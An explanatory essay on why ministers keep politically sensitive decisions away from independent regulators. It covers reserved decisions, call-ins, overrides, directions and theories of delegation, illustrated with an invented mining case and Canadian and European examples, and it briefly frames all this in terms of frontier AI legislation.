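# Why ministers keep politically sensitive decisions from independent regulators, and what this means for frontier AI oversight

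## What an independent regulator is and how ministers keep decisions

An independent regulator is a public body outside the ministries that licenses, inspects and penalises firms under its own legal powers. Examples include energy boards, telecommunications commissions, competition authorities and nuclear safety inspectorates, and central banks are similar in many ways. Legislatures create these bodies so that ministers do not have to settle every licence and tariff themselves, but the same laws often leave the most contested decisions with a minister or the cabinet. For example, Australia opened a National Environmental Protection Agency in July 2026, but the minister still holds primary authority over project approvals, according to *EPBC Act reforms and national EPA commencing soon*, a guide to the country's new environmental statutes by the law firm Clayton Utz. Governments that write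 laws for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them) also have to decide which decisions to give a regulator and which to leave with ministers.

### Why legislatures create bodies outside ministries

A statutory regulator is a public body that is outside any ministry and gets its powers over firms directly from a statute, known as its enabling law. This law creates the regulator and sets its powers, its duties and its relation to ministers. *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, emphasises that a regulator has statutory authority to impose obligations or burdens on others through licensing, permits, inspection and enforcement. An expert committee that can only publish advice is therefore not a regulator.

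Canada's railways show what goes wrong without an independent regulator. A royal commission appointed in 1886 considered the American model of an independent commission, rejected it, and gave railway rates to a sub-committee of the cabinet. Thomson (2020) describes the problems with this arrangement in *A Literature Review on Regulatory Independence in Canada's Energy Systems*. The ministers on the sub-committee knew little about railways and were open to outside influence. Its membership changed constantly, it sat only in Ottawa, and nothing ensured that every interested party was heard. In 1903 parliament created a Board of Railway Commissioners instead. Its members had secure terms, and its decisions on questions of fact were final.

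Expertise is the most obvious reason for such a board, but the OECD gives three others. The first is that governments may break their promises to investors. A government that wants a company to build a pipeline has good reason to promise it a fair tariff. Once the pipeline is built, the company cannot move it, and a government facing an election can win votes by forcing the price down. Investors foresee this, so they stay away or ask for a higher return. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and a regulator whose term outlasts the electoral cycle makes the original promise easier to believe. The second reason is the state's stake in the market. A ministry that owns the national railway is a poor judge of what rival operators should pay to use the track. The third is similar, in that a ministry responsible for promoting mining is poorly placed to inspect the mines.

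The remaining reason for independence is to prevent capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. The case for independence is less clear here. An agency with adequate money of its own is harder for industry to pressure. But the OECD also cites the economists Gual and Trillas, who found that markets with larger incumbent firms tend to have more independent agencies. They suggested that those firms may expect an agency cut off from government to be easier to win over.

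### Five legal forms of ministerial retention

The Canadian law of 1903 gave the cabinet a right to review the new board's decisions, which the legal scholar Hudson Janisch, quoted by Thomson, called a "political safety valve". This is an example of ministerial retention, which means any legal arrangement that lets a minister or cabinet take, block or reverse a decision in the regulator's field. Its opposite is exclusive competence, where the law gives a decision to the regulator alone and no minister may take it or dictate its content. One statute can contain both. The *RSCAS Regulatory Agencies Report 2009* (2009), based on a worldwide survey of agencies, found that the typical regulator has exclusive competence and only a court can reverse its policy decisions, but politicians can still give it policy instructions, open an inquiry into it and control its budget.

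An invented case shows how the forms differ. Eskmoor Copper applies to dig an open pit at the head of a river valley, and farmers downstream object. The enabling law has created a Mines Authority. It also requires whoever takes a decision to publish reasons for it, and allows anyone affected to ask a court to review it. Real statutes differ on these two rules. Under exclusive competence, the authority makes the decision and gives the reasons, and the losing side sues the authority.

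Now suppose the legislature makes the mine a *reserved decision*, one that the law gives to the minister, with the regulator only advising or recommending. The authority still hears the farmers, tests the company's forecasts of water pollution and publishes a report, which advises against the mine, but the minister approves it. The minister must give reasons, and the farmers sue the minister. They can challenge the authority's report only by arguing that its errors made the minister's decision invalid. A few words in a statute may determine whether a regulator decides or recommends. *Understanding regulatory independence* (Holburn and Taylor, 2019) gives a Canadian example. Nunavut's law on its utility rates council was based on the Northwest Territories' statute, but the council only recommends, whereas the Northwest Territories' board decides matters within its jurisdiction.

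A *call-in* is a minister's power to take over a particular case before the regulator decides it. Suppose the authority now normally decides mining applications, and starts hearing Eskmoor's, but the minister calls it in halfway through the hearings. From then on, the minister decides the case, gives the reasons and answers for the decision in court. The minister also has to explain, and can be challenged on, the choice to call in this mine and not the quarry in the next valley. When a legislature reserves a class of decisions for the minister, it does so in advance, without knowing who will apply, whereas a minister who calls in a case already knows who the applicant is.

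An *override*, which comes later still, is a power to reverse or set aside a decision the regulator has already made. The authority refuses the mine and publishes its reasons. Eskmoor petitions the minister, who sets the refusal aside and grants the licence. Anyone can now compare the minister's decision and reasons with the authority's, and the farmers sue the minister. (Had the minister let the refusal stand, Eskmoor would have sued the authority.) Overrides vary in scope. Under the 1959 law that created Canada's National Energy Board, Thomson notes, the cabinet could reject a project that the board had approved, but it could not amend the approval or approve a project that the board had turned down. A minister with only that power could not have granted Eskmoor's licence after the authority refused it.

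Responsibility is hardest to trace when the minister uses a *direction*, a binding instruction to the regulator. A specific direction concerns one case, such as an instruction to grant Eskmoor its licence. The authority signs the licence, writes the reasons and appears in court as the defendant, although the minister decided the outcome. The farmers can also challenge the direction, if they find out about it. A general direction concerns policy. The minister might tell the authority to give weight to the domestic supply of copper, and the authority would then work out what this means for Eskmoor, explain how it applied the instruction and defend the result. A policy statement is a published general instruction, set in advance, that the regulator must follow or take into account in all cases.

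Much of the argument about independence concerns the difference between general guidance and intervention in specific decisions. The OECD holds that a regulator's long-term strategy should follow priorities set by elected representatives, but that its work programme and individual cases should be free of interference. Thomson reports that the Economic Council of Canada, a former advisory body, reached a similar view on grounds of accountability. It said ministers should issue general directions in advance instead of reviewing individual decisions afterwards, so that they defend their policy publicly and answer for it at elections. In practice, according to The Regulatory Review's *Building Independent and Accountable Regulators* (2022), 59 per cent of regulators can receive government guidance on long-term strategy, 37 per cent on their work programme and 23 per cent on individual decisions.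 Guidance need not be binding, so these figures probably overstate how many regulators can be given binding directions. Some governments can nevertheless give very detailed directions. Holburn and Taylor found that Newfoundland and Labrador's government can direct its utilities board on the rate of return that a utility earns, and that Ontario's can require its energy board to hold, or not to hold, a hearing on certain matters.

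The last form, *ministerial approval of rules or codes*, applies to the standards that firms must meet rather than to individual applications. The regulator drafts the standards, but they bind nobody until the minister signs them. Suppose the Mines Authority writes a stricter code for the dams that hold back mining waste, and the minister doesn't sign it. The authority still decides Eskmoor's case, gives the reasons and defends them in court, but it has to judge the dam by the old code. The farmers have little to challenge, because the minister has taken no decision that a court could easily review unless the law sets a deadline or requires reasons for a refusal to sign. Yet the minister may have helped the mine more than an override would have, and every later applicant benefits too.

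### Influence without a formal decision, and independence in practice

A minister who holds none of these five powers can still influence a regulator. The executive appoints the heads of most regulators. Independent panels help nominate the leaders of only 46 per cent of regulators, according to the OECD's *Governance of sector regulators*. The OECD adds that governments can dismiss most regulators' leaders, though the law usually limits the grounds. Of the regulators that the OECD surveyed for its 2016 study, 88 per cent receive their budgets a year at a time, which gives governments a regular chance to show displeasure. The legislature can also rewrite or repeal the enabling law. Holburn and Taylor use the term "sovereign risk" for the risk that this government or the next one changes the regulator's authority altogether, and they point out that Canada's constitution does not protect regulatory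 independence.

Unlike retention, these levers leave the decision on the mine with the authority, which matters to both Eskmoor and the farmers. If the minister cuts the authority's budget or declines to reappoint its chair, no document connects that action with the case, and nobody has to give the farmers reasons for it. A dismissed chair may have a claim in court, but the farmers almost certainly do not.

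Formal independence is the insulation from politicians that is written into the law (fixed terms, limits on dismissal, own funding). Actual independence is how far the regulator decides without political influence in practice, and it can be greater or less than the law suggests. The OECD observes that a regulator inside a ministry may be more independent than one that is a separate body. A regulator with good legal protection may also give in to pressure. In 2011 Canada's telecommunications commission, the CRTC, ruled in favour of usage-based billing, which ties internet charges to the amount of data a customer uses. Customers and small internet providers protested. According to Thomson, following Janisch, the law let the cabinet review such rulings by a set procedure, but the industry minister instead warned that the government would scrap the ruling unless the commission rescinded it. The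 commission reopened the matter, officially on its own initiative. The government then chose not to extend the chair's contract, though the commission's formal independence remained unchanged throughout.

Formal independence is much easier to measure than actual independence, because researchers can score it from statutes and questionnaires. The OECD uses a scale from 0 to 6, and the average for utility regulators in its member countries rose only from 4.11 in 2018 to 4.14 in 2023. Holburn and Taylor judge actual independence by how little a government uses the powers it holds. This indicator is sensible but ambiguous, because a minister also has no need to intervene when the regulator already anticipates what the minister wants.

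### What makes a decision politically sensitive

Ministers have little interest in most of what regulators do, such as checking the calibration of gas meters, because it is unlikely to lose them an election. Political salience, the attention that voters, parties and the press pay to an issue, rises when people can see who wins and who loses. They could see this with internet bills in 2011, and they can in Eskmoor's valley, where it is clear who gets the jobs and whose water is spoiled. Large revenues also raise salience, because royalties from a big mine or an oil field pay for other things a government has promised. Ministers also take an interest in decisions that affect national security, such as the sale of a port or a mine to a foreign state, or relations with a neighbour, such as a dam on a shared river. Irreversible harms concern them too, because a government can correct a badly set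 tariff the next year but cannot undo the loss of a species or an aquifer.

Canadian history suggests that political controversy can lead governments to give regulators more independence as well as less. When a decision could lose a government an election, ministers may want to control it, or they may want somebody else to take the blame. In 1956 the federal government cut off debate in parliament to force through a pipeline bill, a move that is said to have contributed to its defeat the following year. In 1959 its successor created the National Energy Board, with more independence than earlier federal regulators had. Thomson concludes that political controversy used to bring Canadian regulators more independence, but has brought them less since the 2000s.

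### Two readings of retention

On the democratic reading, ministers keep certain decisions because they involve value judgments as well as technical ones. Hydrologists can estimate how much copper will reach the river, but they have no special standing to say how many jobs would justify it. The energy lawyer Rowland Harrison, whose work Thomson reviews, argues that even with the best science, approving a major resource project requires society to make fundamental choices of value, balancing economic, environmental and social considerations. Voters can remove a minister who chooses badly, but not a commissioner. The OECD's *Organisation of public administration* (2021) examined ten governments in the Western Balkans and on the European Union's eastern borders, and found regulators so autonomous that they often operated as a fourth branch of government, "not accountable to anyone in practice".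 The danger is real, but the finding applies only loosely to Canada or Australia, because the countries studied have weak ministries and many hastily created agencies.

A rival, less flattering explanation is that the last word gives ministers something to trade. A minister who decides on a mine can bargain with the company, the union or the member of parliament for the valley. The OECD sees a particular problem when interested parties press ministers and legislators to change a regulator's decision. Keeping the decision also lets a government avoid binding itself. It can announce an independent authority, gain credit with investors, and still be able to go back on the promise once the mine is dug. Harrison, though sympathetic to the argument from values, saw something of this in Ontario's directions to its energy board. As Thomson reports his view, the province respected the board's independence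 in principle but kept the means to avoid outcomes it disliked.

A clause that reserves large mines to the minister is consistent with either account, because on both we would expect ministers to keep the decisions that voters and firms care about most. How ministers use the power is better evidence. If they keep decisions to take democratic responsibility for them, we would expect them to depart from expert advice mainly where values are in dispute, and to do so openly, with reasons, in forms that leave them answerable, such as the reserved decision. If they keep decisions to grant favours and escape commitments, we would expect them to depart from advice mainly where a well-organised group stands to gain or investors have already sunk their money, and to prefer less visible methods, such as issuing an unpublished direction, leaving a code unsigned or letting a chair's term run out.

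## Theories of what politicians delegate and what they keep

The democratic and self-interested explanations of why ministers keep decisions are both loose enough to fit almost any statute. Economists and political scientists have developed more precise theories by specifying what politicians and regulators want, then working out which decisions a politician would delegate. These theories make different predictions about contested decisions such as the Eskmoor mine, so evidence can help to choose between them.

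### Ability, effort and re-election

Alesina and Tabellini (2005), in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?*, compare a politician, who wants to win the next election, with a "bureaucrat", who wants to look competent. By a bureaucrat they mean the head of an independent body, such as a central bank governor, who cares what future employers, colleagues or historians will think. Whoever holds a task produces an outcome y, which is the sum of ability θ and effort a:

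y = θ + a

Voters see the outcome but cannot tell how much of it reflects ability and how much reflects effort. Ability follows a normal distribution with mean θ̄ and standard deviation σ, and policymakers choose their effort before they know their own ability. Each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last. Effort can also stand for restraint, because a politician who takes fewer private benefits from office (rents) leaves voters better off, just as one who works harder does.

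Onlookers estimate the bureaucrat's ability by taking the outcome and subtracting the effort they expected. One more unit of effort therefore makes the bureaucrat look one unit more able. The bureaucrat works until the marginal cost of effort, C′(a), equals α, the value of a unit of perceived talent:

C′(a) = α

Onlookers expect exactly this much effort and allow for it when they judge a bureaucrat's ability, so he would look less able than he is if he worked less.

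For the politician what matters is a threshold. Voters re-elect an incumbent whose outcome is at least as good as they would expect from an average challenger, and anything above that level wins nothing more. Extra effort is worth making only because it raises the chance of reaching the threshold. If holding office is worth 1, the politician works until

C′(a) = 1/(σ√(2π))

The right-hand side is the height of the bell curve of ability at its centre.

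Suppose that effort costs a²/2, so its marginal cost is a, and that α is 1. The bureaucrat's effort is then 1, whatever the spread of ability, σ. The politician's effort is 0.40 if σ is 1, and 1.99 if σ is 0.2. When politicians are about equally able, the outcome depends mostly on effort, and one who slackens slightly is almost sure to lose.

An effort of 1.99 would cost the politician about 1.99, but an even chance of winning an office worth 1 is worth only 0.5, so the politician would do better to make no effort and lose. With these costs, the formula gives a sensible answer only if σ is above roughly 0.4.

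### Why net rents decide what is delegated

Now suppose there are two tasks. The politician keeps one and either keeps the other or gives it to a bureaucrat. Alesina and Tabellini show that this choice does not affect the politician's chance of re-election if voters are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average outcomes. Voters expect the challenger to work as hard as the incumbent, so the incumbent wins if their ability is above average. The chance of that is one half, however the tasks are divided. Voters do not punish a bad choice about delegation either, because they expect the challenger to make the same choice.

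Since the odds are always even, politicians consider only net rents, meaning the benefits of holding a task minus the effort of doing it. They therefore delegate laborious work and keep work that yields favours.

The same numbers show how little voters' interests affect the politician's choice. With σ at 1, a politician who keeps both tasks puts 0.28 units of effort into each, down from 0.40 for a single task. Effort falls because voters judge the two results together, which makes the politician less sure that effort will decide the verdict. The total cost of effort is 0.08 whether the politician keeps one task or two. The politician is therefore indifferent between the two arrangements, although voters get 1.40 units of effort if the bureaucrat takes the second task and only 0.56 if the politician keeps it. If the tasks call for similar abilities, uncertainty grows, effort falls further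 and the politician strictly prefers to keep both. Alesina and Tabellini give immigration and security as an example.

The argument assumes that voters know who is responsible for each task. The authors concede that the result could fail if voters were uninformed, or if the way a politician allocated tasks was a sign of ability. The assumption fits a reserved decision, which the minister signs, much better than it fits an unpublished direction.

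### Dividing gains and bearing risk

The election odds do change when a task involves dividing something among voters. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, a politician divides a cake of size θ + a among three voters and needs two of their votes, so two voters get half each and the third gets nothing. The favoured two expect the incumbent to keep favouring them. They don't know whom the challenger would favour, so they expect a third of an average cake if the government changes. The incumbent is re-elected if half of the actual cake is at least as big as a third of an average one, so even a fairly incompetent politician can win.

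If average ability is 1, σ is 1 and costs are as before, the politician's effort falls from 0.40 to 0.36 and the chance of re-election rises from 50 to about 67 per cent. The politician always keeps the redistributive task because re-election is more likely and takes less effort.

This advantage comes from what voters know about the two candidates, not from redistribution itself. If the favoured voters were sure that the challenger would look after them too, the odds would return to one half. A minister who approves the Eskmoor mine gains a good deal if the opposition's position is unclear, because the miners can be sure only of the minister's support, but much less if the opposition has promised to approve it too.

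Whether politicians keep a task also depends on whether lobbies compete over it. A lobby can offer campaign money, which helps the politician win votes elsewhere. But if one lobby has all the bargaining power, it pays only just enough to get its way, so the politician gains little from the task and may as well delegate it. If several lobbies compete, the politician can get more from them by keeping the task. Alesina and Tabellini use this to explain why politicians hold on to trade policy, where many industries compete for protection, but often delegate the regulation of a single industry. By the same logic, a minister should care more about keeping control of a licensing round in which six oil companies bid than of a dispute over what the country's only pipeline may charge.

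Voters who dislike risk prefer an incumbent they know to a challenger they do not, even when the incumbent is slightly below average. They learn most about the incumbent from a "safe" task, whose outcome depends only on ability and effort. On a risky task, luck also affects the outcome, so they learn less and the incumbent's advantage shrinks. This gives the politician an electoral reason to keep the safe task and leave the risky one, and any bad luck, to the bureaucrat. However, luck also hides a lack of effort, so the politician can get away with doing less on the risky task.

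The paper's abstract states without qualification that politicians prefer to delegate risky policies, but its formal result is only that they face a trade-off between votes and rents. Which of the two matters more can depend on how risk-averse voters are. Suppose that luck varies as much as ability (with σ still at 1) and that voters have constant risk aversion. If their risk aversion is 1, the incumbent's chance of re-election is 69 per cent with the safe task and 64 per cent with the risky one, and the extra votes are worth the extra effort. If it is 0.3, the chances are 56 and 54 per cent, and the politician would rather keep the risky task.

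The model therefore predicts that politicians will keep tasks that let them share out gains or collect rents, and will delegate risky tasks if voters are risk-averse enough. Alesina and Tabellini point out that, consistent with this, politicians control taxation and trade policy while central banks control monetary policy. This is weak support because they set out to explain those cases. A better test would use fields they did not have in mind, such as mines and fisheries.

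### When an elected decision-maker is better for society

Politicians may choose to keep different tasks from those voters would want them to keep. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alesina and Tabellini used nearly the same model to ask who should hold a single task if society could decide in advance. When ability and luck both have a standard deviation of 1, the bureaucrat's effort is 0.50 and the politician's is 0.28. When the standard deviation of ability is only 0.2, the bureaucrat's effort drops to 0.04, because good results are then weak evidence of talent, while the politician's rises to 0.39. So a bureaucrat is the better choice for technical work that few people do well, and a politician for work that almost anyone could do if they tried.

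When the task is to divide a fixed sum among voters, whether they should prefer a bureaucrat or a politician depends on whether society can tell the bureaucrat what a fair division is and trust him to carry it out. If it can, cautious voters prefer the bureaucrat, who will not leave a third of them with nothing. If his division would be arbitrary, they are safer with a politician, who at least has to satisfy a majority. Alesina and Tabellini cite work by the economist Stuti Khemani on India, where two commissions distributed money to the states. Transfers by the commission of independent experts were more consistent with the stated aims of equity than transfers by the commission that included politicians.

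In *Bureaucrats or politicians?*, Alesina and Tabellini (2008) find that when policy involves several tasks, politicians are preferable for those where the public's preferences may change or losers need to be compensated. Bureaucrats are preferable where short-term thinking is a danger or vested interests have large stakes. An earlier draft (Alesina and Tabellini, 2004) illustrates compensation with a highway that benefits most people but harms the owners of the land. A politician can put together a package that compensates the owners, while an agency told to build the best possible highway has no reason to compensate them and may lack the authority. The draft also says that bureaucrats resist vested interests better only where the courts are good enough to deter bribery.

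These results give some support to the democratic reading of retention. A minister can approve the Eskmoor mine and also pay for a new water supply for the farmers, which the Mines Authority probably cannot do. But the company's large stake in the outcome is a reason to leave the decision with the authority. The public interest and the politician's interest differ most clearly here, because campaign money from competing companies gives voters a reason to want an independent regulator to decide and gives the minister a reason to keep the decision.

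The 2004 draft also suggests a middle course, in which politicians set the goal and the agency chooses how to reach it. In Britain, for example, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates. This division is similar to the distinction between general and specific directions.

### Credible commitment

Another group of theories starts from time inconsistency, the problem that makes investors doubt a promise of fair pipeline tariffs. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do what is best at every moment and still get a worse result than if it had bound itself. They call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best available given what people have already done. Such a policy ignores how people's expectations of it shaped those actions.

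One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody built houses there, but once people have built them, the best policy is to pay for dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government pays. A law against building on the plain makes a difference, while a declaration that the government will never build a levee does not if everyone expects it to relent. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, it would be efficient to let everyone use it freely, but inventors who expected that would invent less.

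Kydland and Prescott recommended rules. The move from rules to independent agencies came later, notably in 1985, when the economist Kenneth Rogoff argued for giving monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied similar reasoning to regulation. Majone (2000) argues that the European Commission was losing credibility as it became more political and more closely tied to parliament, and that part of the remedy was to delegate more powers to independent European agencies.

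On this theory, a government that wants investors to believe its promises should give up contested decisions completely, especially when it will later be most tempted to break its word. An override defeats the purpose, because investors will expect the minister to use it. If Eskmoor has to spend a billion dollars on a mine before it sells any copper, the authority alone should decide whether to revoke or tighten its licence.

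Three pieces of evidence count against commitment as a full explanation. Alesina and Tabellini observe that taxation and public spending suffer from broken promises at least as badly as monetary policy does, yet governments almost never delegate them. Thatcher and Stone Sweet, in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, describe how Western European states gave independent bodies power over utilities and telecommunications, where companies have large sunk investments, but also over media pluralism and even health and welfare benefits, where sunk investment is a weaker reason to delegate. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European legislation that gave powers to the Commission and found that legal constraints were in general more common where the reason for delegating was credibility than where it was efficiency. This is surprising, as he noted, because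 a government that delegates to make its promises credible should not want many controls. However, the Commission is an unusual agent because it acts for member states, and his result may not carry over to a national mines regulator.

The theory also assumes that independent bodies take a longer view than governments. *The crisis of long-termism* disputes this for the European Union, arguing that volatility and government by emergency have undermined the claim of bodies such as the European Central Bank to pursue long-term goals. If that is right, investors have less reason to find an independent regulator reassuring.

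### Blame shifting

The political scientist Morris Fiorina offered a more cynical account in 1977. As Alesina and Tabellini summarise it, politicians delegate so they can blame the agency when things go badly and take credit when things go well. Christopher Hood later listed the allocation of responsibility among the methods officeholders use to avoid blame, alongside managing the news and choosing policies that are hard to fault. He stressed that people tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. A minister who pleases a thousand miners and angers a thousand farmers may therefore lose votes overall.

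On this account, ministers would delegate the decisions that make the most enemies. They may also want to influence the outcome without appearing to. Alesina and Tabellini say that European politicians often blame the European Commission in public for constraining them, but sometimes welcome the constraint in private and may even suggest wording for its recommendations.

The same paper argues that there must be some limit to this. If politicians could always claim success and disown failure, they would delegate everything, and it is hard to see who would agree to run the agencies. The limit is that voters excuse a minister only if the agency is fully in charge. Voters still hold a minister who keeps some control responsible, so the minister has no reason to give up the rest. The paper uses this to explain why governments do not delegate even narrow, technical parts of tax policy.

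### Fear of losing office

Politicians may also delegate because they expect to lose power. Terry Moe, a political scientist who developed this idea in the late 1980s, started from the fact that public authority passes to whoever wins the next election, including any powers the current government has reserved for its own ministers. A government that expects to lose therefore has reason to protect its policy from its successor through an independent board, long terms of office and detailed procedures, even though these reduce its own control now. Moe added that opponents also take part in the design, and press for rules that will weaken an agency they dislike.

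This can look like credible commitment because a government restricts later decisions in both cases, but here it is constraining its successor rather than itself. The predictions differ too. A government that fears defeat should be most eager to insulate the decisions over which the parties disagree, because its successor would reverse them, while a government that feels safe should keep them. For example, a party that wants to protect rivers and expects to lose office within a year would give the Eskmoor decision to an authority whose members it had just appointed for seven years. If the same party had a large majority and four years to go, it would let its own minister decide.

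### Conflict over policy

Another theory, which David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran developed in their work on the United States Congress, treats delegation as a trade-off between expertise and control. In a simplified version, suppose a legislature has a preferred water quality for the river below the mine but does not know how much harm the mine would do. Its loss is the square of the distance between the actual water quality and the one it wanted. If it decides without expert help, its expected loss is s², where s is the standard deviation of the harm it cannot predict. The Mines Authority can predict the harm, but it will use its knowledge to reach its own preferred water quality, which is a distance d from the legislature's. If the legislature delegates, its loss is d², so it should delegate if d is smaller than s.

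If s is 2, a legislature that decides for itself loses 4. It would lose 1 by delegating to an authority whose aims differ from its own by 1, but 9 if their aims differed by 3, so it should delegate only in the first case. Politicians delegate contested decisions when the facts are hard to establish and the regulator shares their aims, and keep them when the regulator does not share their aims.

John Huber and Charles Shipan extended this reasoning to the wording of statutes. Legislators who distrust an agency can write detailed instructions into the law if they have the time and skill. They have less need to if courts or other bodies will constrain the agency. A legislature can therefore formally delegate a contested decision and still settle much of it in advance.

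In a parliamentary system the cabinet usually controls the legislature, so in practice ministers make the choice themselves. A ministry with its own hydrologists has a lower s, so its minister needs the authority less. A minister who appoints the head of the authority can also lower d without changing the law. Ministers should therefore want reserved decisions and overrides most when they face a regulator that their predecessors appointed.

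### Why ministers keep decisions that make enemies

Ministers often keep controversial decisions, although the blame-shifting theory predicts that they will delegate them. Statistical studies also tend to find more accountability rules where political salience is high. Alesina and Tabellini's distinction between sharing out gains and bearing risk can explain part of this. A decision may be controversial because people disagree about who should benefit, or because something could go badly wrong. Their model predicts that ministers will keep the first kind of decision and delegate the second. For example, a minister might decide who gets a mining licence but leave inspection of the waste dam to the regulator. Granting the licence earns the gratitude of the miners and the company. Inspecting the dam would win the minister no votes while it held, and would expose them to blame if it burst.

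But one decision often involves both tasks. Approving the pit creates jobs and also puts the river at risk. The model gives no general answer for such decisions because it treats the two tasks as separate. Timing may determine whether the minister keeps the decision, since the jobs will arrive before the next election, while the pollution may take twenty years to appear. If so, we would expect ministers to keep approvals that bring early gains and late harm, and to be more willing to delegate those that bring early harm.

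The model accounts less well for losers. In it, the voter who gets no cake casts one of three votes, for the other side. Real losers also organise, protest and persuade others, and if Hood is right, their anger outweighs the winners' gratitude. The model therefore suits a new mine, which has visible winners, better than the closure of a fishery, where everyone nearby loses something at once. If ministers also keep painful decisions like the closure, coalition-building cannot fully explain which decisions they keep.

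Security decisions do not fit these theories either. When a foreign state wants to buy a port, the minister may have few benefits to distribute and a great deal could go wrong. Both blame shifting and the model's prediction about risk therefore suggest that the minister should delegate the decision, but ministers rarely do. Alesina and Tabellini note that foreign policy is conducted almost exclusively by politicians, but the best explanation comes from their normative papers, which is that nobody can write down the goals in advance.

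The main weakness of these models is that in them the politician must either keep a task or give it up entirely. The 2004 draft explicitly rules out joint control, but call-ins and overrides are forms of joint control, and even some central bank laws contain override clauses. A minister with an override can leave dull cases to the regulator and step in when there are votes to win, but voters can also blame the minister for failing to step in. In Canada's internet billing dispute of 2011, the cabinet's power of review gave angry customers good reason to press the government as well as the commission.

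This suggests that ministers may also keep politically sensitive decisions because they would be blamed anyway and would rather choose the outcome they have to defend. We can distinguish this motive from coalition-building by how ministers react to proposals to abolish their power to override the regulator. A minister who mainly wants to escape blame should welcome abolition, since complete delegation would finally provide an excuse, while one who uses the power to reward supporters should resist it.

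The table sets out what each account predicts for a contested decision, and what would count for and against it.

| Account | Who should hold a contested decision | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition-building and rents | The minister, if there are licences, jobs or revenues to share out; the regulator, if the main issue is the risk of failure | Ministers keep allocation but delegate safety, and depart from advice to help organised groups | Ministers give up allocation willingly, or keep decisions that offer only risk |
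| Public interest | The minister, if values are unsettled or losers need compensation; the regulator, if the work is technical | Ministers depart from advice openly, on questions of value, and compensate losers | Departures mostly favour well-organised interests, or concern technical findings |
| Credible commitment | The regulator alone, especially where investors have sunk their money | Governments give up overrides in those fields, and investment becomes easier to attract | Overrides survive, and ministers use them, where sunk investment is largest |
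| Blame shifting | The regulator, if the decision will make more enemies than friends | Ministers give powers away after a controversy and leave their remaining powers unused | Ministers take powers back after a controversy |
| Fear of losing office | The regulator, if the government expects defeat; the minister, if it feels safe | Governments transfer powers shortly before elections they expect to lose | Transfers bear no relation to electoral prospects |
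| Policy conflict | The minister, if the regulator has different aims and the ministry has its own experts | Ministers overrule regulators more often when their predecessors appointed the leaders | Ministers overrule their own appointees just as often |

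## Statistical studies of independence in law and in practice

Credible commitment, fear of losing office and the other explanations predict that governments will protect different regulators from their own ministers. To test these predictions on more than a few cases, researchers use each regulator's enabling law to score its formal independence, and judge its actual independence mostly by how long agency heads keep their jobs and whether they have party ties.

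### Scoring an enabling law

The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi developed the best-known scale. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) applied it to 106 regulators of telecommunications, electricity, financial markets, competition, pharmaceuticals, food safety and the environment in 17 Western European countries. The scale has five equally weighted parts, and every answer scores between 0 and 1. The table shows the scores for an invented law governing Eskmoor's Mines Authority.

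| Part | The authority's rules and their scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Five-year term (0.60); minister appoints (0); no dismissal over policy (0.67); no other government post (1); one reappointment allowed (0.50); no legal requirement that the head be independent (0) | 0.46 |
| Board | The same rules | 0.46 |
| Government and parliament | Law declares the authority independent (1); annual reports to government (0.67) and parliament (0.67) for information only; only a court can overturn decisions (1) | 0.84 |
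| Money and organisation | Income from fees and the government (0.50); shared control of the budget (0.33); own control of organisation (1) and staffing (1) | 0.71 |
| Powers | No other body regulates mines (1) | 1.00 |
| Total | Average of the five parts | 0.69 |

This is the same score as the Swedish pharmaceuticals regulator's, and well above the average of 0.41. If the legislature let the government overturn any of the authority's decisions without conditions, one answer would fall from 1 to 0 and the total would drop by 0.05. Allowing the head and the board members to hold other government posts would lower the total by 0.07, although it would do far less to increase the minister's control.

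A decision reserved for the minister may not affect the score. The question about overturning decisions covers only those over which the agency has exclusive competence, and a minister has no need to overturn a decision that the authority never took. The score also depends on how officials see the arrangement, because Gilardi collected his data through questionnaires to them. An official who thought the authority and the government regulated mines together would score the authority's powers at 0.25, which would lower the total to 0.54, while one who saw the authority as the sole regulator of mine safety, and large approvals as a separate matter, would leave the total at 0.69. The scale reliably shows that ministers have kept decisions only when they have kept all of them, as with the roughly 20 per cent of Gilardi's regulators that score 0 because a ministry does the regulating itself.

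Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, objected that Gilardi had no evidence for his weights, and that he often treated a law's silence on a point as a sign of low independence. They put his questions to regulators around the world and analysed the answers from 175 of them much as an examiner would analyse a test. A good exam question is one that strong candidates answer correctly more often than weak ones. In a simplified form of their model, the tendency of agency i to have protective rule j is

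x*ᵢⱼ = αⱼ + βⱼθᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here θ is the agency's overall formal independence, α reflects how readily legislatures grant the rule, and ε is random error. β measures how well the rule separates more independent agencies from less independent ones, so it serves as the rule's weight.

Hanretty and Koop dropped four items whose weights were negative or close to zero: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, what the agency must report to parliament, and whether it has exclusive competence. So regulators with long terms and strong protection from dismissal were hardly more likely than weakly protected ones to have exclusive competence. Ministers seem to share the powers of strongly protected regulators about as often as those of weakly protected ones.

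Hanretty and Koop had expected this, because an agency can have few powers and still use them independently. But it means a legislature could reserve decisions on every large mine for the minister without changing the authority's independence score. Studies that use such scores can show how freely regulators take the decisions they have been given, but they are much weaker evidence about the decisions ministers kept.

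### Which regulators get legal protection

Gilardi used his scores to test two of the theories. After allowing for differences between countries' politics, he found that regulators of electricity and telecommunications scored 0.32 higher than regulators of pharmaceuticals, food safety and the environment. Financial and competition regulators scored 0.22 higher than that same group. This fits the theory of credible commitment, since utilities have the most sunk investment. Environmental regulation, which would cover much of the dispute over Eskmoor's pit, is in the group where governments gave regulators the least independence.

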